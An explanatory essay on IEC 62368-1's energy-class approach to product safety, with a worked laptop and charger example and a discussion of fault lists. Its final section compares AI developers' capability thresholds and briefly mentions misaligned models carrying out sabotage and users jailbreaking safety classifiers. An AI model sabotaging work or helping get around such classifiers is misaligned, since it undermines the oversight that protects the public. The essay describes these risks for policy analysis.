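The interlock can make people switch off the dangerous parts before the cover opens, or it can cut the supply automatically as the cover moves. In the automatic design, the energy must fall to the permitted class within two seconds. Some parts take longer, such as a heavy rotor that keeps turning or a heated roller that stays hot. The manufacturer must then put a warning on the door or cover that gives the waiting time.

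Unlike a fixed panel, an interlock has to operate every time the cover is opened, so IEC 62368-1 requires it to be fail-safe. After any single fault in the interlock, the space behind the cover must be at the permitted class, or the cover must stay locked shut. If the available data do not show that the moving parts are durable enough, the tester operates the interlock 10,000 times, which equals about nine years of use by someone who opens the cover three times a day.

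Pushing a test finger into the opening must not switch the power back on. Only a skilled person may override the interlock, and doing so must take deliberate effort. Afterwards the interlock must reset itself, or the equipment must not run normally until the skilled person has restored it. If ordinary people can reach the override, using it must require a tool.

### Carelessness, children and intent

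These rules all rely on IEC's assumption that nobody will create a danger on purpose, which limits what the designer has to prevent. A steel finger pushed with 30 newtons represents a curious or careless person, not someone with a drill. No practical enclosure would keep out everyone determined to get in.

The assumption also explains why a few screws can count as adequate protection. Almost any adult can use a screwdriver, but few will open a power supply and touch the mains by accident. Developers of AI models cannot make the same assumption, because some of the people they worry about want to cause harm.

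IEC expects people to misuse products in predictable ways. Ecma's list of conditions that an ordinary person might create already included covered vents, a wrongly set voltage selector and batteries inserted backwards. IEC also considers metal objects, such as a dropped paper clip, entering through openings. If such an object could bridge dangerous parts, openings above ES3 and PS3 circuits must be more than 1.8 metres from the floor or meet further requirements.

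IEC expects people to ignore the instructions in one case, which is mounting. If a product has screw holes or somebody sells a bracket for it, the tester must consider every likely mounting position, whatever the manual allows. A set-top box designed to lie flat may end up on its side on a wall, with its vents in the wrong place.

Small button batteries need the most detailed precautions, because a child who swallows one can suffer severe internal burns within two hours and may die. The child puts the battery in their mouth on purpose but does not mean to be injured, so the case falls within IEC's assumption. The rules cover batteries up to 32 millimetres across in equipment that children are likely to reach, but exempt professional equipment and batteries soldered in place.

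The standard requires more than a warning here. Opening the battery compartment must take either a tool, with a minimum turning force and at least a quarter turn, or two separate movements at the same time. The tester replaces the battery ten times, drops portable equipment three times from a metre (ten times for a remote control) and strikes the battery door. A hand-held remote control must also withstand a crushing force of 330 newtons. The tester then pushes on the door with a test finger for ten seconds. The door must still work, and the battery must stay out of reach or stay in place when pulled by a hook with a force of about 20 newtons.

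The rules for button batteries depend little on energy classes. The standard has no numbered classes for chemical hazards, so a designer cannot use the general table to work out how much protection a button battery needs. Instead, the standard describes a particular danger to children and prescribes a construction to prevent it, much as the older standards would have done.

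## A laptop and its charger, classified

A laptop with a plug-in charger contains most of the kinds of energy source that IEC 62368-1 covers. The device in this example is invented, and its values are illustrative. The laptop has a 14-inch screen, a fan, vents and a metal underside. Its charger plugs directly into a 230-volt socket, has no earth connection and supplies 20 volts at up to 5 amperes. Ordinary people use both, and children may be nearby.

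The limits come from the 2018 edition. Laboratories still use its European version. For example, Waltek Testing Group's *Test Report* (2026) applies it to a wall charger that arrived for testing in January 2026.

A test report normally includes a table of energy sources. The version that the testing company Sporton International fills in lists six kinds of energy, sorted by where the energy comes from. The table below also shows who can reach each source and how a tester confirms the protection.

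| Source | Form of energy | Value | Class | Who can reach it | Safeguard | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mains input | Electrical | 230 V (325 V peak) | ES3, PS3 | Nobody | Double or reinforced insulation; charger case | High voltage, test finger, drops |
| Input capacitor | Electrical | 330 nF at 325 V | ES3 until it discharges | Anyone who touches the plug's pins | Discharge resistors | Voltage 2 seconds after unplugging |
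| Charger output | Electrical | 20 V, 5 A | ES1; PS2 or PS3 | Anyone | None against shock; fire protection in the laptop | Voltage and power, with and without faults |
| Lithium battery | Electrical, chemical | 16.8 V, 60 Wh | ES1, PS3; no chemical class | Nobody without a tool | Protection circuit, fire enclosure | Charging, fault and drop tests |
| Underside | Heat | 46 °C | TS1 | Anyone | None | Temperature, with and without faults |
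| Fan | Motion | 5,000 rpm | MS1 | Possibly a child's finger | None | Calculation |
| Screen and indicator | Light | Low-power LEDs | RS1 | Anyone | None | Check of the LED data |
| Loudspeaker | Sound | 2 W | None | Anyone | None | None |
| Weight | Motion, in a fall | 1.6 kg | MS1 | Anyone | None | Weighing |
| Edges | Motion, of a hand | Rounded | MS1 | Anyone | None | Inspection |

Shenzhen HUAK Testing Technology's *CE-LVD Test Report* (2021), a draft, gives similar results for a real laptop, a 1.9-kilogram model from the American computer maker Purism. It puts the laptop in class 1 for shock, heat, light and mechanical injury, and in PS2 for fire. It lists no class 3 source because the mains voltage stays inside a separately certified charger.

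The draft also contradicts itself. It records passes for tests that overcharge and drop a lithium battery, but elsewhere lists the laptop as having no battery. It puts the outer case in TS1 but marks the touch temperature limits as not applicable. Readers of such a table therefore need to check that a measurement supports each class.

### The plug and the capacitor behind it

Nobody can touch the mains inside the charger because its plastic case has no openings. If it had vents, they would have to keep the test finger from touching any bare ES3 part. Many chargers contain parts above 420 volts peak, which would also need an air gap between them and the finger, at least 0.2 millimetres for voltages up to 1,000.

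The standard also limits the extra torque that a plug-in charger puts on the wall socket to 0.25 newton-metres, measured about an axis 8 millimetres behind the face of the socket. A 200-gram charger with its centre of mass 40 millimetres in front of the socket produces about 0.09 newton-metres, so it passes easily.

The capacitor is harder to protect people from, because pulling out the plug exposes its voltage on the pins. A 330-nanofarad capacitor with a tolerance of 10 per cent counts as 363 nanofarads, which makes the limits 60 volts for ES1 and 120 volts for ES2. The standard requires the voltage on the pins to be within the ES1 limit two seconds after an ordinary person unplugs the charger, or within the ES2 limit if there is a fault.

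A 2-megohm resistor across the capacitor lowers the voltage from 325 to about 21 volts in two seconds. The designer can fit two such resistors in parallel, so that if one breaks, the other can still discharge the capacitor. This doubles the power wasted while the charger is plugged in, from about 26 to 53 milliwatts. The designer can instead use a single resistor that has passed conditioning and overload tests, which the standard does not require the tester to break.

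The measurement needs a meter with a resistance of about 100 megohms, because a common voltmeter would help to drain the capacitor.

A much larger capacitor usually sits behind the rectifier, which converts alternating current to direct current. At 100 microfarads and 325 volts, it stores about 5 joules. The rectifier stops this charge from reaching the pins, but a technician who opens the charger could touch the capacitor's terminals. The standard's clause on electric shock is stricter than its general rule for skilled people. It requires the designer to place or guard bare ES3 conductors so that a technician is unlikely to touch them by accident.

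### An output on the edge of two classes

The charger's 20-volt output is well within the ES1 limit of 60 volts, so its metal contacts can be bare. Its fire class is less certain, because its rated power of 100 watts (20 volts × 5 amperes) is the most that PS2 allows, and a real current limiter has a tolerance. If the charger can supply 5.25 amperes for more than five seconds, its output reaches 105 watts and the circuit is PS3. Setting the limiter safely below 5 amperes would keep the circuit in PS2, but the laptop could not then draw the full power printed on the charger.

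The cautious choice is to treat the laptop's charging circuit as PS3. If the manufacturer decides to contain a fire rather than prove that no fault will start one, that circuit needs a fire enclosure.

The laptop's safety also depends on its charger, which another company may have made. According to CUI's *IEC 62368-1*, a guide for equipment makers, the standard applies to external adapters shipped with a product as well as to power supplies built into it. A company that buys chargers from a supplier should therefore check their certification.

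### The battery, the hot underside and the easier rows

The battery is ES1 because it reaches only 16.8 volts when full. But if its internal resistance is 0.1 ohms, a fault with the same resistance would draw 84 amperes and turn about 700 watts into heat. A protection circuit should cut off the current, but that circuit may be the component that fails, so the battery is PS3 in this example. Shenzhen HUAK Testing Technology classified the Purism laptop's battery as PS2, which would be correct if the battery could not supply more than 100 watts even after a single fault. The ES and PS classes don't cover the chemicals inside the cells, for which the standard has separate battery rules.

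For the underside, the designer first has to decide how long people touch it. People rest laptops on their legs, so the limits for contact over a minute apply, 48 °C for TS1 and 58 °C for TS2. The tester then measures the temperature under different conditions:

| Condition | Underside | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy use on a desk | 46 °C | Within the TS1 limit |
| Vents covered, as by a cushion | 54 °C | Within the TS2 limit, which is allowed |
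| Temperature control disabled | 56 °C | Within the TS2 limit, which is allowed |

The underside is therefore TS1 and needs no safeguard. If it reached 52 °C in normal use, it would be TS2 and an ordinary person would need protection from it. The designer could slow the processor to keep the metal cooler, but this would reduce performance. The manufacturer could also claim that people touch the underside only for a few seconds when they lift the laptop, which would raise the TS1 limit to 60 °C. That claim would be hard to justify because people also use laptops on their laps.

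The fan has a moving mass of 10 grams and a radius of 30 millimetres. At 5,000 revolutions per minute, the factor *K* in the fan formula is 135, and the MS1 sum is 0.33 + 0.06 = 0.39. This is well below 1, so the vents don't have to keep fingers away from the blades.

The screen's light is harmless, but its glass could cut someone if it broke. IEC 62368-1 requires an impact test for ordinary glass that people can touch and that exceeds 0.1 square metres in area or 450 millimetres in its largest dimension. It also requires the test for smaller glass that keeps people away from class 3 sources other than PS3. A 14-inch screen covers less than 0.06 square metres and measures 356 millimetres from corner to corner, so it doesn't need the test. A 24-inch monitor with ordinary glass would need it.

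The laptop's loudspeaker has no sound class because IEC 62368-1 limits sound only from personal music players, and a laptop generally isn't one. Headphones could still be as loud plugged into the laptop as into a phone.

### A fault that raises the output to 30 volts

The charger holds its output at 20 volts by measuring it and feeding the result back to a control chip on the mains side. Suppose a component in this feedback circuit fails and the output rises to 30 volts.

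The output is still ES1, because 30 volts is half the limit. Under the rule for mixed supplies, it could also carry 15 volts of alternating ripple and remain ES1. IEC counts a component as a safeguard if its failure changes the class of an energy source. This failure does not change the shock class, so the component needs no special qualification as a safeguard against shock.

If the same failure raised the output to 70 volts, the charger would not comply, and the designer would have to add something that cuts off the excess voltage.

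Many chargers send the feedback signal through an optocoupler, a component that passes the signal as light across an insulating gap. This insulation is a safeguard against electric shock because it separates the mains from the output. The signalling function is not a safeguard in this example, since losing the signal would not increase the risk of shock.

The fire class can change even though the shock class stays the same. If the 5-ampere limit still works, the faulty charger can supply up to 30 × 5 = 150 watts, which is PS3. The tester has to connect the laptop's normal load to find out how much of that power the laptop would draw. The extra voltage may ruin the laptop, but this matters under the standard only if it also creates a danger.

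### A breakdown between mains and output

If only a single layer of basic insulation separated the mains from the output, and that layer broke down, the output contacts and any metal part of the laptop connected to them could be at 230 volts with respect to earth. This voltage drives 115 milliamperes through the 2,000-ohm resistor that testers can use in place of a body. That is 23 times the ES2 limit for alternating current, so this one failure would turn a harmless contact into an ES3 source.

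One basic layer of insulation is therefore not enough, so IEC 62368-1 requires a double or reinforced safeguard between the mains and the circuits that supply a touchable output. With double insulation, if one layer fails, the other keeps the output in ES1. Reinforced insulation must be strong enough on its own, which the tester checks by applying a high voltage.

To set the test voltage, the tester works out three values and uses the highest. This example assumes mains surges of up to 2,500 volts and a peak working voltage of 500 volts across the insulation:

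| Basis | Basic or supplementary insulation | Reinforced insulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mains surges | 2,500 V | 4,000 V |
| Peak working voltage | 650 V | 800 V |
| Temporary overvoltage on the mains | 2,000 V | 4,000 V |

The tester normally applies the voltage for a minute while the charger is still hot from the temperature test. Reinforced insulation must withstand 4,000 volts, eight times the voltage across it in normal use. The insulation fails if the current rises uncontrollably, but a single brief flashover does not count as a failure.

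Most chargers like this one also have a small capacitor across the insulation to reduce interference. It constantly passes a small current, which people sometimes feel as a faint tingle when they touch a metal laptop. At 253 volts, 10 per cent above the normal supply, a 2.2-nanofarad capacitor passes about 0.17 milliamperes. The ES1 limit is 0.5 milliamperes, so the laptop's metal parts are ES1 by current even if their voltage to earth is well above 30 volts.

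### Reducing the charger to 65 watts

The designer can avoid the uncertain fire class by lowering the current limit from 5 to 3.25 amperes. The charger then supplies 20 × 3.25 = 65 watts, which is clearly PS2. Even if the feedback fault raises the output to 30 volts, the charger can supply only 97.5 watts, as long as the current limit still works. The laptop's charging circuit no longer needs a fire enclosure or has to follow the rule about paper clips falling through openings above PS3 circuits. The Purism laptop has almost the same rating, 19 volts at 3.42 amperes.

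The change makes charging slower when the laptop is in use. If the laptop uses 50 watts, the original charger has 50 watts left for the battery and can fill its 60 watt-hours in about 1.2 hours, ignoring losses. The smaller charger has 15 watts left and takes four hours. If a program raises the laptop's use to 80 watts, the battery has to supply the 15 watts that the smaller charger can't, and a full battery runs down in four hours while plugged in.

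A limit of 15 watts would put the charging circuit in PS1, which needs no supplementary fire protection, but the charger could barely run an idle laptop. With either limit, the charger's case must still contain the PS3 mains circuit. The laptop also keeps the fire enclosure around its battery, because the battery stores the same energy however slowly it charges.

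## Which failures the standard still has to list

HBSE promises that a designer who grades every energy source does not have to foresee every way a product could fail. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. All the harm that the standard covers comes from a transfer of energy.
2. Products contain only a few forms of energy, and engineers know them all.
3. A designer can measure each source, or declare it class 3 without measuring it.
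4. A safeguard works regardless of what event exposed the person to the energy.

Each of the four premises is largely true, but IEC 62368-1 still lists particular failures for cases where they do not hold. If they held without exception, a designer could class the energy sources, fit the safeguards and ignore the history of accidents.

### Harm without a transfer of energy

The table of injuries in the introduction to the 2018 edition supports the idea that harm comes from energy. In it, IEC traces fibrillation to electrical energy, amputation to moving parts, hearing loss to sound and organ damage to chemical reactions. Most of the injuries that a printer or a television could cause fit in that table.

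Choking does not fit the energy-transfer model. A child who inhales a small plastic part is in danger because air can't reach the lungs, and the part delivers no energy. Thomas Lanzisero, a UL engineer, covers such cases in an In Compliance article on ASSET, UL's extension of HBSE. In his wider model, the source can be an object or a substance as well as energy. The transfer can also be out of the body, as when something cold draws heat from it, or it can consist of blocking something the body needs.

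This keeps the three boxes of the original model but loses the scale, because a small part has nothing comparable to voltage that a tester can measure as it rises from harmless to painful to injurious. Somebody has to know that children choke on small parts before deciding to check a product for them.

IEC also makes the premise easier to defend by limiting what the standard covers. The introduction lists electromagnetic energy among the forms that can injure people, but the scope excludes exposure to electromagnetic fields, as well as static discharge, flammable liquids, and alpha and beta radiation. Other standards cover some of these dangers, but a designer who has graded every source under IEC 62368-1 has still not considered every way the product's energy could hurt someone.

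### Familiar energy, unfamiliar failures

The claim that products contain only a few known forms of energy is more reliable than a list of the ways they can fail, because new products rarely add a form of energy but can fail in new ways.

Some equipment, for example, cools its circuits by immersing them in an insulating liquid. This involves only electricity and heat, which engineers have measured for well over a century. If the liquid leaks out, the parts may overheat, so IEC counts its partial or total loss as an abnormal condition. Ecma International's corresponding list from 2002 did not include this condition. Someone had to think of testing for a leak, because knowing the forms of energy was not enough to identify the need for it.

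### The faults that a tester has to create

Measurement seems to free the tester from guessing about accidents, since a voltmeter gives the same reading whatever the product's history. But the class also depends on abnormal and single fault conditions, so the tester needs to know which ones to create. Annex B of the standard lists them. These are some examples:

| Condition | What the tester does |
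| --- | --- |
| Blocked vents | Covers them with card, one surface at a time |
| Use on a bed or blanket | Covers the vents in the bottom, sides and back together |
| Overloaded output | Connects the worst possible load, including a short circuit |
| Batteries inserted backwards | Tries every possible arrangement |
| Wrong paper or a paper jam | Loads the wrong type, size or amount, or causes a jam |
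| Seized fan | Locks the rotor |
| Failed temperature control | Short-circuits or disconnects it, whichever is worse |
| Relay stuck on | Keeps it energised |
| Failed transistor or chip | Disconnects one lead or joins two |

The instructions can be very specific. The card over the vents must weigh at least 200 grams per square metre, and it hangs freely from its upper edge at the back and sides. The tester need not cover a vent on top of the product if the surface there slopes between 30 and 60 degrees, because an object would slide off. If people are likely to use a product on bedding, the manufacturer can print a warning not to cover the vents instead of testing the product with all of them covered.

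The list has not shrunk as the method has matured. Ecma's annex had seven entries for abnormal conditions that an ordinary person might create. The equivalent part of IEC's annex has thirteen, although some overlap.

IEC calls its examples a minimum. The tester also has to study the equipment and its instructions for other conditions that "might reasonably be expected to occur". Deciding what is reasonable takes judgement, and Lanzisero points out that a jury may make that decision after an accident.

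A defender of HBSE can reply that most of these faults are generic. A resistor may crack, corrode or come loose from its solder, but the tester covers all three cases by disconnecting it once. Annex B therefore replaces a long list of causes with a much shorter list of effects, which an engineer can apply to a new circuit design.

Even the shorter list can be long. A transistor with three leads has six possible faults, because any of the three leads could disconnect and any of the three pairs of leads could touch. A chip with eight leads has 36, and one with 64 leads has 2,080. The tester uses the circuit diagram to rule out faults that could not affect safety, which requires understanding how the circuit might fail.

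Shorts and open circuits also leave out partial failures, such as those that could overheat a component in the 5-volt, 8-ampere supply described earlier.

The fault tests can also correct the earlier analysis by revealing a hazard that a calculation missed. After a single fault, any flame must go out within ten seconds without igniting the parts around it. The standard then treats any part that showed flames as a potential ignition source, even if the designer had not identified it as one.

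Declaring a source class 3 avoids much of this work, but not for parts that people touch, such as a charger's output contacts.

### Safeguards that fail one at a time

The main strength of HBSE is that a good barrier works against causes that nobody predicted. An enclosure that keeps a finger away from the mains works no matter what the person was reaching for.

The barrier itself can fail, however, so IEC 62368-1 requires the tester to introduce faults one at a time. Any further damage a fault causes counts as part of that fault, as when a shorted transistor burns through a wire. The tester does not combine two unrelated faults, or test a broken thermostat together with a blocked vent.

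Two unrelated failures are unlikely to happen on the same day, which is a good reason not to test every pair of faults. A circuit with 400 possible single faults has 79,800 pairs. But the first failure may go unnoticed for years. Suppose a thermostat fails unnoticed in one product in a thousand each year. Among a million products that are five years old, about 5,000 then have a broken thermostat. If one owner in ten covers the vents that year, about 500 products have both a broken thermostat and covered vents, although the tester found each condition safe separately.

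IEC 62368-1 exempts some components, including certain thermostats, capacitors and optocouplers, from fault tests if they meet demanding standards of their own. This moves part of the list of failures into the component standards. The committees that wrote those standards have already studied how the parts fail, so the designer of the finished product does not have to.

A note at the start of Ecma International's 2002 standard advises engineers to examine circuits and construction using fault tree analysis, failure modes and effects analysis, or a similar method to establish whether safety is involved.

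A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. An electric shock, for example, requires both a dangerous voltage and a person touching it, so the engineer asks what could cause each of them. In failure modes and effects analysis, the engineer starts instead with a single component and asks how it could fail and what would follow.

Energy classes make a fault tree smaller. If a source cannot exceed class 1 even after a fault, it cannot supply a dangerous voltage, so the engineer can omit every event that might lead someone to touch it. Ecma did not expect either the classes or the failure analysis to replace the other.

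### Button batteries

The rules for button batteries exist because of a particular accident that a designer would have no reason to expect from the energy classes. A 3-volt lithium cell needs no safeguard based on its voltage or power. Its voltage is a twentieth of the ES1 limit, and if its internal resistance is 10 ohms, it can deliver at most 0.225 watts, far below the 15-watt limit for PS1.

More than 80 per cent of swallowed objects pass through the body without trouble, according to the medical article *Button battery ingestion in children is potentially fatal*. A button battery can lodge in a child's oesophagus, where moist tissue connects its two poles. Dikkers and Ebels (2025), in *Morbidity and mortality from ingested button batteries higher than generally known*, explain that the current splits water and produces hydroxide at the negative pole. The pH there reaches 12 or more, and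 the alkali dissolves the tissue. Even a battery too weak to run a remote control can do this, because it still has considerable voltage.

This is a transfer of energy, so it fits the basic model of injury. But IEC set the ES1 voltage limit for dry skin, and the harm here comes from a chemical reaction inside the body. Dikkers and Ebels attribute much of the rise in recorded injuries during the 1990s to 3-volt cells replacing 1.5-volt ones. Both kinds are ES1, so the injuries got worse while the electrical class stayed the same.

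*Making Families Safer from Button Cell or Coin Battery Dangers*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), gives 27 deaths and an estimated 54,300 injuries treated in emergency rooms from 2011 through 2021. A 2023 CPSC statement instead dates at least 27 cases to 2016–21 and says that more than 70 children have died in all. *CPSC publishes mandatory safety rule for consumer products*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, cites 32 deaths from 2011 to March 2023. The exact toll is unclear, but every count is large enough to justify a special rule.

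Poison centres have recorded many more cases, most of them less serious. *A Review of Button Battery Ingestions in Children* (Amodio and Lightman, 2025) reports over 83,000 battery ingestions by American children between 1985 and 2017, more than 77 per cent of them by children under six. It also reports a tenfold rise in complications between 1999 and 2019. It gives the rise in yearly ingestions over the same period as 66.7 per cent, but its rates of 6.98 and 10.46 per million people imply about 50 per cent.

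Dikkers and Ebels estimate that 3,000 to 8,000 people a year worldwide, mostly children, die or suffer serious complications. Their lower figure starts from 10 reported ingestions per million people, or 81,000 worldwide. They assume that 0.72 per cent of these lead to death or serious complications, which gives 583 cases. They triple this because doctors report so few injuries, then raise it to 2,429 because children make up a larger share of the population worldwide than in North America. They increase the total to 3,000 to allow for countries where children wait longer for treatment.

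The tripling is the weakest step because it assumes that unreported ingestions are as dangerous as reported ones, but parents and doctors may be more likely to report a serious case. The estimate is better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its exact size. Even deaths can be hard to track. *Profiling cases of button battery ingestion*, a study of Canadian poison centre data, mentions two child deaths, in 2021 and 2022, but notes that Canada's hospital coding system has no code for these injuries.

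The 2018 edition of IEC 62368-1 already required battery compartments to be hard for children to open. In 2023 CPSC made a similar rule mandatory for American consumer products under Reese's Law, which Congress passed in 2022. According to BCLP, the CPSC rule allows the same two ways of securing the compartment as the IEC standard.

A secure compartment doesn't protect a child from a spare battery in a drawer or a used one on a table. Dikkers and Ebels want manufacturers to change the battery itself so that it stops supplying current, or supplies less, once a child has swallowed it. Several companies have filed patents for such designs. These batteries would be closer to the ideal of HBSE because they would limit the energy at its source, however the child found them. But engineers are working on them only because doctors recorded what happened to children who swallowed batteries.

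### Lithium battery packs

A tester classifies a rechargeable lithium battery by the power it can deliver at its terminals, but a cell can also start a fire from within. If damage or a manufacturing defect lets its electrodes touch, the cell heats itself, and disconnecting the product does not stop the reaction. A circuit that limits the output to 100 watts makes the output PS2 but doesn't limit the heat from an internal short.

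IEC 62368-1 therefore has a separate annex for batteries, Annex M. Annex B refers testers to it for charging and discharging, both in normal use and after a single fault, and for batteries inserted backwards. The laptop report described earlier also records overcharge and drop tests on a lithium battery. These tests cover particular events that engineers know to be dangerous, so the battery's class alone would not give a designer a complete list of tests.

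Annex M also covers exploding batteries. IEC's general rule forbids explosions in normal use and under abnormal conditions. It allows an explosion after a single fault if it injures nobody and the equipment still meets the other applicable requirements. The rule has no classes for explosions, so the tester judges them by the outcome.

UL's engineers also used more than energy classes to study lithium-ion battery fires. Lanzisero reports in In Compliance that they still treated a fire as a release of energy, but combined fault trees with failure modes analysis to work out which combinations of events could start one. They presented the work at a NASA battery workshop in 2009.

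### When protection depends on software

Ecma International gave process controllers and air traffic control systems as examples of equipment that might need extra requirements. An air traffic control screen with only class 1 energy sources could still contribute to a collision by showing an aircraft in the wrong place.

IEC 62368-1 leaves such questions of functional safety to other standards, chiefly IEC 61508. This makes sense for the air traffic screen, because the energy that kills people comes from the aircraft, but it is harder to defend when software protects people from the product's own energy.

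The symposium paper that In Compliance reprinted in 2025 gives the example of a large network switch with a tray of fans. If one fan seizes, the others keep the switch cool, but if a fan short-circuits internally, it shorts the supply that all the fans share. A protective circuit then cuts power to the whole tray, and the switch heats up quickly because it keeps running without fans.

To prevent a fire, a small controller in the tray has to report the fault to the main processor, which then has to signal the power supply to shut down. The paper criticizes IEC 62368-1 for giving no method to judge whether such a chain of hardware and software is reliable enough. A tester can short a fan and watch the switch turn itself off, but one success does not show that the software would respond correctly while it was busy or after an update.

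The response also has to be quick enough. Suppose the switch becomes dangerously hot 90 seconds after the fans stop. If the controller takes up to 60 seconds to detect the fault, the processor another 20 to respond and the power supply 15 to shut down, the shutdown can take 95 seconds, which is too late even if all three work as designed.

A remote update can change an energy class. The 30-gram fan from the earlier example is MS1 at 3,000 revolutions per minute. If new software raises the speed to 8,000, the MS1 sum rises from 0.30 to about 1.23, and a fan with plastic blades becomes MS2. An ordinary person then needs a safeguard that the original product did not have.

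The paper proposes adding a control loop to the three-block model, so that sensors monitor the energy and a controller adjusts it. It borrows methods from functional safety, such as asking, for each function, what happens if there is more of it, less of it, none, or a delay. The answers form a new list of failures, although a systematic one. For a command to speed up a fan, the list would include the command never arriving and the command arriving too late.

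IEC 62368-1 accounts for how long energy acts on a body, so the paper overstates its case when it treats time as largely absent from the electrical and radiation classes. The limits for electrical pulses depend on their length, and one of the two methods for music players adds up a listener's exposure over a week. But the standard lacks a general method for deciding how quickly a control system must act.

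Under Annex B, the shorted fan counts as the one permitted fault. Lanzisero suggests a stricter count. If a product relies on a protective system, he would take the situation it protects against as given and count the failure of the protection as the single fault. The tester would then start with the shorted fan and still have to check what happens if the controller fails to respond.

### Safety as a problem of control

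Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a deeper objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that safety is a problem of control rather than of component failure. In her account, accidents happen when the software, people and organisations that control a system don't keep its behaviour within safe limits. This can happen even if every component works as specified, so a list of component failures would not cover it.

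One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Most likely, a jolt from the unfolding legs produced a brief signal that the software interpreted as contact with the ground, so it shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. The sensors and the software did what their designers had specified, but the designers had not allowed for how the two would interact.

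An energy model can describe the crash, since the lander hit the ground with too much kinetic energy, but it is less useful for preventing such a crash. An engineer who graded the engines as a dangerous energy source would see switching them off as a safeguard, but here switching them off caused the accident.

Most products under IEC 62368-1 are easier to protect because they are safe when they are off. If a television's control software malfunctions, a fuse can cut the power, and the viewer loses only the picture. The designer can also limit the hardware so that no command makes it dangerous. If the fan's motor could not exceed 7,000 revolutions per minute at its supply's maximum voltage, the fan would stay MS1 whatever command the software sent. Such limits are a strong reply to Leveson where a product can do its job within them.

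Cutting power does not help where stopping is itself dangerous or where the product has to use dangerous energy at the right moment. Stopping can be dangerous even in ordinary computing equipment. Cutting power to a network switch's fan tray is the correct response to a short circuit in the tray, but it also removes the cooling that the rest of the switch needs. A designer has to examine the whole system to see the problem.

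### How much shorter the list becomes

A circuit board with 200 two-lead components, each of which could short-circuit or become disconnected, has 400 possible single faults. Suppose 150 of the components are in a low-voltage circuit whose supply keeps it within ES1 and PS1 even after a fault, and none of them can raise the voltage or controls a motor, heater or battery. The engineer can rule out their 300 faults as causes of shock or fire without studying each one, because the circuit lacks the energy to cause either.

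The engineer still has to consider the remaining 100 faults, along with blocked vents, spilled liquids and other results of reasonably foreseeable use. If the board runs software that protects someone, the engineer also has to consider late or wrong commands. A product with a button battery must meet a rule prompted by injuries to children. Grading energy shortens the list of failures and directs attention to the dangerous parts of a product, but the list is still necessary.

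## How AI developers already grade capabilities

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the program on data. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. Their developers cannot predict everything a new model will be able to do, so they have to test it. They look especially for dangerous capabilities, which could cause severe harm, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous capability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed.

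Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a set of capability thresholds. Each developer wrote its own rules and grades its own models, whereas electronics manufacturers share one standard.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets four thresholds. One concerns misaligned AI, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

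| Domain | Where the line lies | What Anthropic plans to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage | Filters, vetted access, tests by hired attackers, security controls |
| New chemical and biological weapons | The model could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | The same protections over more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
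| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Public reports on the model's abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Records of all critical development work, security research, tests for misalignment, outside review |

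Anthropic calls the first two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

CB-2 shows how a developer can make such a line more precise without a unit of measurement. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The experts it means number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon would have to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic also compares the team's prospects with what they would be if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Without a fixed year, each new model would look less dangerous just because the previous one was already available.

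The main safeguards at CB-1 are classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' prompts and the main model's output and block dangerous material. Users try to get around them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks and hires people to look for them. It also protects the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

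Some users get an exemption. The web page that records the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan for vetting partners, such as safety testers, to compensate for giving them weaker filters. Anthropic would judge how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial the intended use was.

Anthropic's own specialists draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, receive the report after the decision. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

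### From required controls to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, looked more like IEC 62368-1 because it defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate controls in place before reaching the next level.

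Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still uses the levels to describe existing protections, but it found lists of controls too rigid for future models. Anthropic thinks developers should instead make a strong argument that a catastrophe is unlikely, and it suggests what that argument would probably need to include. For CB-2, it expects security roughly equal to level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 4 is meant to stop most attacks by leading state hacking groups.

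That level of security is one of the recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk and its own protections are weaker. Critics regard this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which includes the loss of the unconditional commitment to slow down or stop.

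Anthropic has also changed the thresholds. It has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. In 2025 it gave up a plan to define each safety level's tests before reaching that level, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It decided instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. IEC, by contrast, uses the same three class numbers for very different hazards.

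### Meeting a threshold by forecast

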